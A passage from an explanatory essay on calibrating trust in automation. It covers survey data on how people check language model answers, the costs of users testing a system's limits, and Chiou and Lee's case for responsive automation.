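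Some loss of trust was reasonable, because these people seem not to have known that the model could invent things. But the example could not show which of the answers they had already received were false, so they doubted all of them. These are individual comments, and Ryser and colleagues did not measure the example's average effect. Of the people who described how false answers had affected them, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

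### How people decide which answers to check

Most language model users in the survey had their own rules for checking answers. About 38% said they always checked, 51% that they checked selectively, and 11% that they never did. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on what might happen if the answer was wrong.

One person said they were more likely to check an answer if an error would have serious consequences, if they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. The first condition follows the same logic as checking a ship's position more often near shoals. The second makes sense because people are more likely to miss an error in a subject they don't know.

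The third part is less reliable. Several people said they checked an answer when it seemed strange. This will catch obvious errors but miss the plausible false answers that concern Ryser and colleagues.

Another person wrote that they trusted the information completely when an error would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. A chatbot does not become less accurate because a question is important. This person may have been describing how much they check, which should depend on the stakes. Their important questions may also have been harder, which would justify lower trust. Designers should not assume from such answers that the person knows which kinds of question the model handles badly.

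People may also check answers less often than they say they do. Some respondents said they always verified answers but also described accepting summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on language model output without checking its accuracy. They recruited their own respondents through university channels, LinkedIn and email, and these respondents may have been unusually careful. One in five respondents wanted language models to cite their sources consistently, and some wanted a confidence score. A score that tracked accuracy would help them choose what to check.

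### Testing a system to find its limits

Users can also look for a system's limits themselves. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that people keep doing this for as long as they use a system, because the system, the work and the conditions all change. For example, an operator might give a diagnostic aid old cases with known answers, then alter one symptom to see whether the diagnosis changes as it should.

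Testing could also break the feedback loop that keeps an operator from discovering that a repaired pump works again. Suppose a trial run wastes $20 of milk if the pump is still faulty. If the pump works, automatic mode will save $2 on each of the next 100 runs. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that the pump works is more than about 9%. If a faulty run could cause a $10,000 shutdown, the chance would have to be above 98%. Operators would then need a simulator or some other safe way to test.

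Testing also takes time. To be 95% confident that a function fails less than once in 100 uses, an operator needs about 300 tests in a row without a failure. A system with ten functions and five kinds of conditions would need about 15,000 tests, or 250 hours at one minute each. No operator could do this alongside other work, and a system update might outdate the results.

Fixed limits are much easier to find than rare random failures. Suppose a cruise control system can brake up to some limit between 0.1 and 0.5 g. A driver who tested the middle of the remaining range each time could locate the limit to within 0.025 g in four tests, but on average two of them would exceed it. Working up in steps of 0.025 g would exceed it only once, but could take 16 tests. Even one test beyond the limit could cause a crash on a public road, so the manufacturer should do this testing and tell drivers the result.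 Operators' own tests are most useful where mistakes do little harm and the manufacturer could not foresee the conditions.

### Is calibration the right goal?

John Lee, co-author of the 2004 review, later questioned whether designers should make calibration their main aim. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that research on calibration neglects both the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation and what the whole system achieves, such as cooperation and resilience (the ability to recover when something goes wrong). They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting by making automation responsive to the people who work with it.

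To calibrate their trust, users have to discover what a system can do and match their trust to it. A responsive system can also change what it does to suit the user. Suppose a driver repeatedly brakes before the cruise control does. In an ordinary car, a calibrated driver learns how late the cruise control brakes and compensates. A responsive car might leave a longer gap, or ask whether the driver wants one. Its performance then depends partly on the driver's behavior, so the driver cannot simply match their trust to a fixed capability.

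Making a system's errors easier to correct can also reduce the harm from misplaced trust, even if the trust becomes no more accurate. In the earlier example of the AI agent, the student's expected loss was three minutes per email. If the student could recall a wrong email and correct it in one minute, the expected loss would be three seconds.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't want to calibrate their trust during a crisis. Pilots who tried early prototypes of an AI aid for choosing a diversion airport wanted its trustworthiness guaranteed and refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust it. They seemed to prefer an aid that unobtrusively pointed out relevant information to one that ranked their options at the moment of decision. This feedback was preliminary, but it supports helping people throughout the events that lead to a decision.

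Responsive automation still requires calibrated trust. The driver of the responsive car has to know whether it will brake for a stopped queue. Detecting what the driver wants is also another function that can fail, as it did at Nagoya, where the autopilot failed to identify what the pilot wanted. A driver who expects a car to detect every sign of discomfort may trust it too much, and one who does not know why it has changed its behaviour may find it harder to predict.

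Chiou and Lee's argument is most persuasive for systems that share work with people over a long period, where each side can adjust and many errors are reversible. It is weaker for an emergency brake or an engine fire bell, which may act once, with no time for any exchange. Their article reviews the literature and offers a framework, so it does not show that responsive systems produce better results than well-calibrated trust in ordinary ones. An experiment could give some people a fixed system with accurate information about its limits and others a system that adapts to them, then measure how well each group performs and how quickly it recovers from the same failures.
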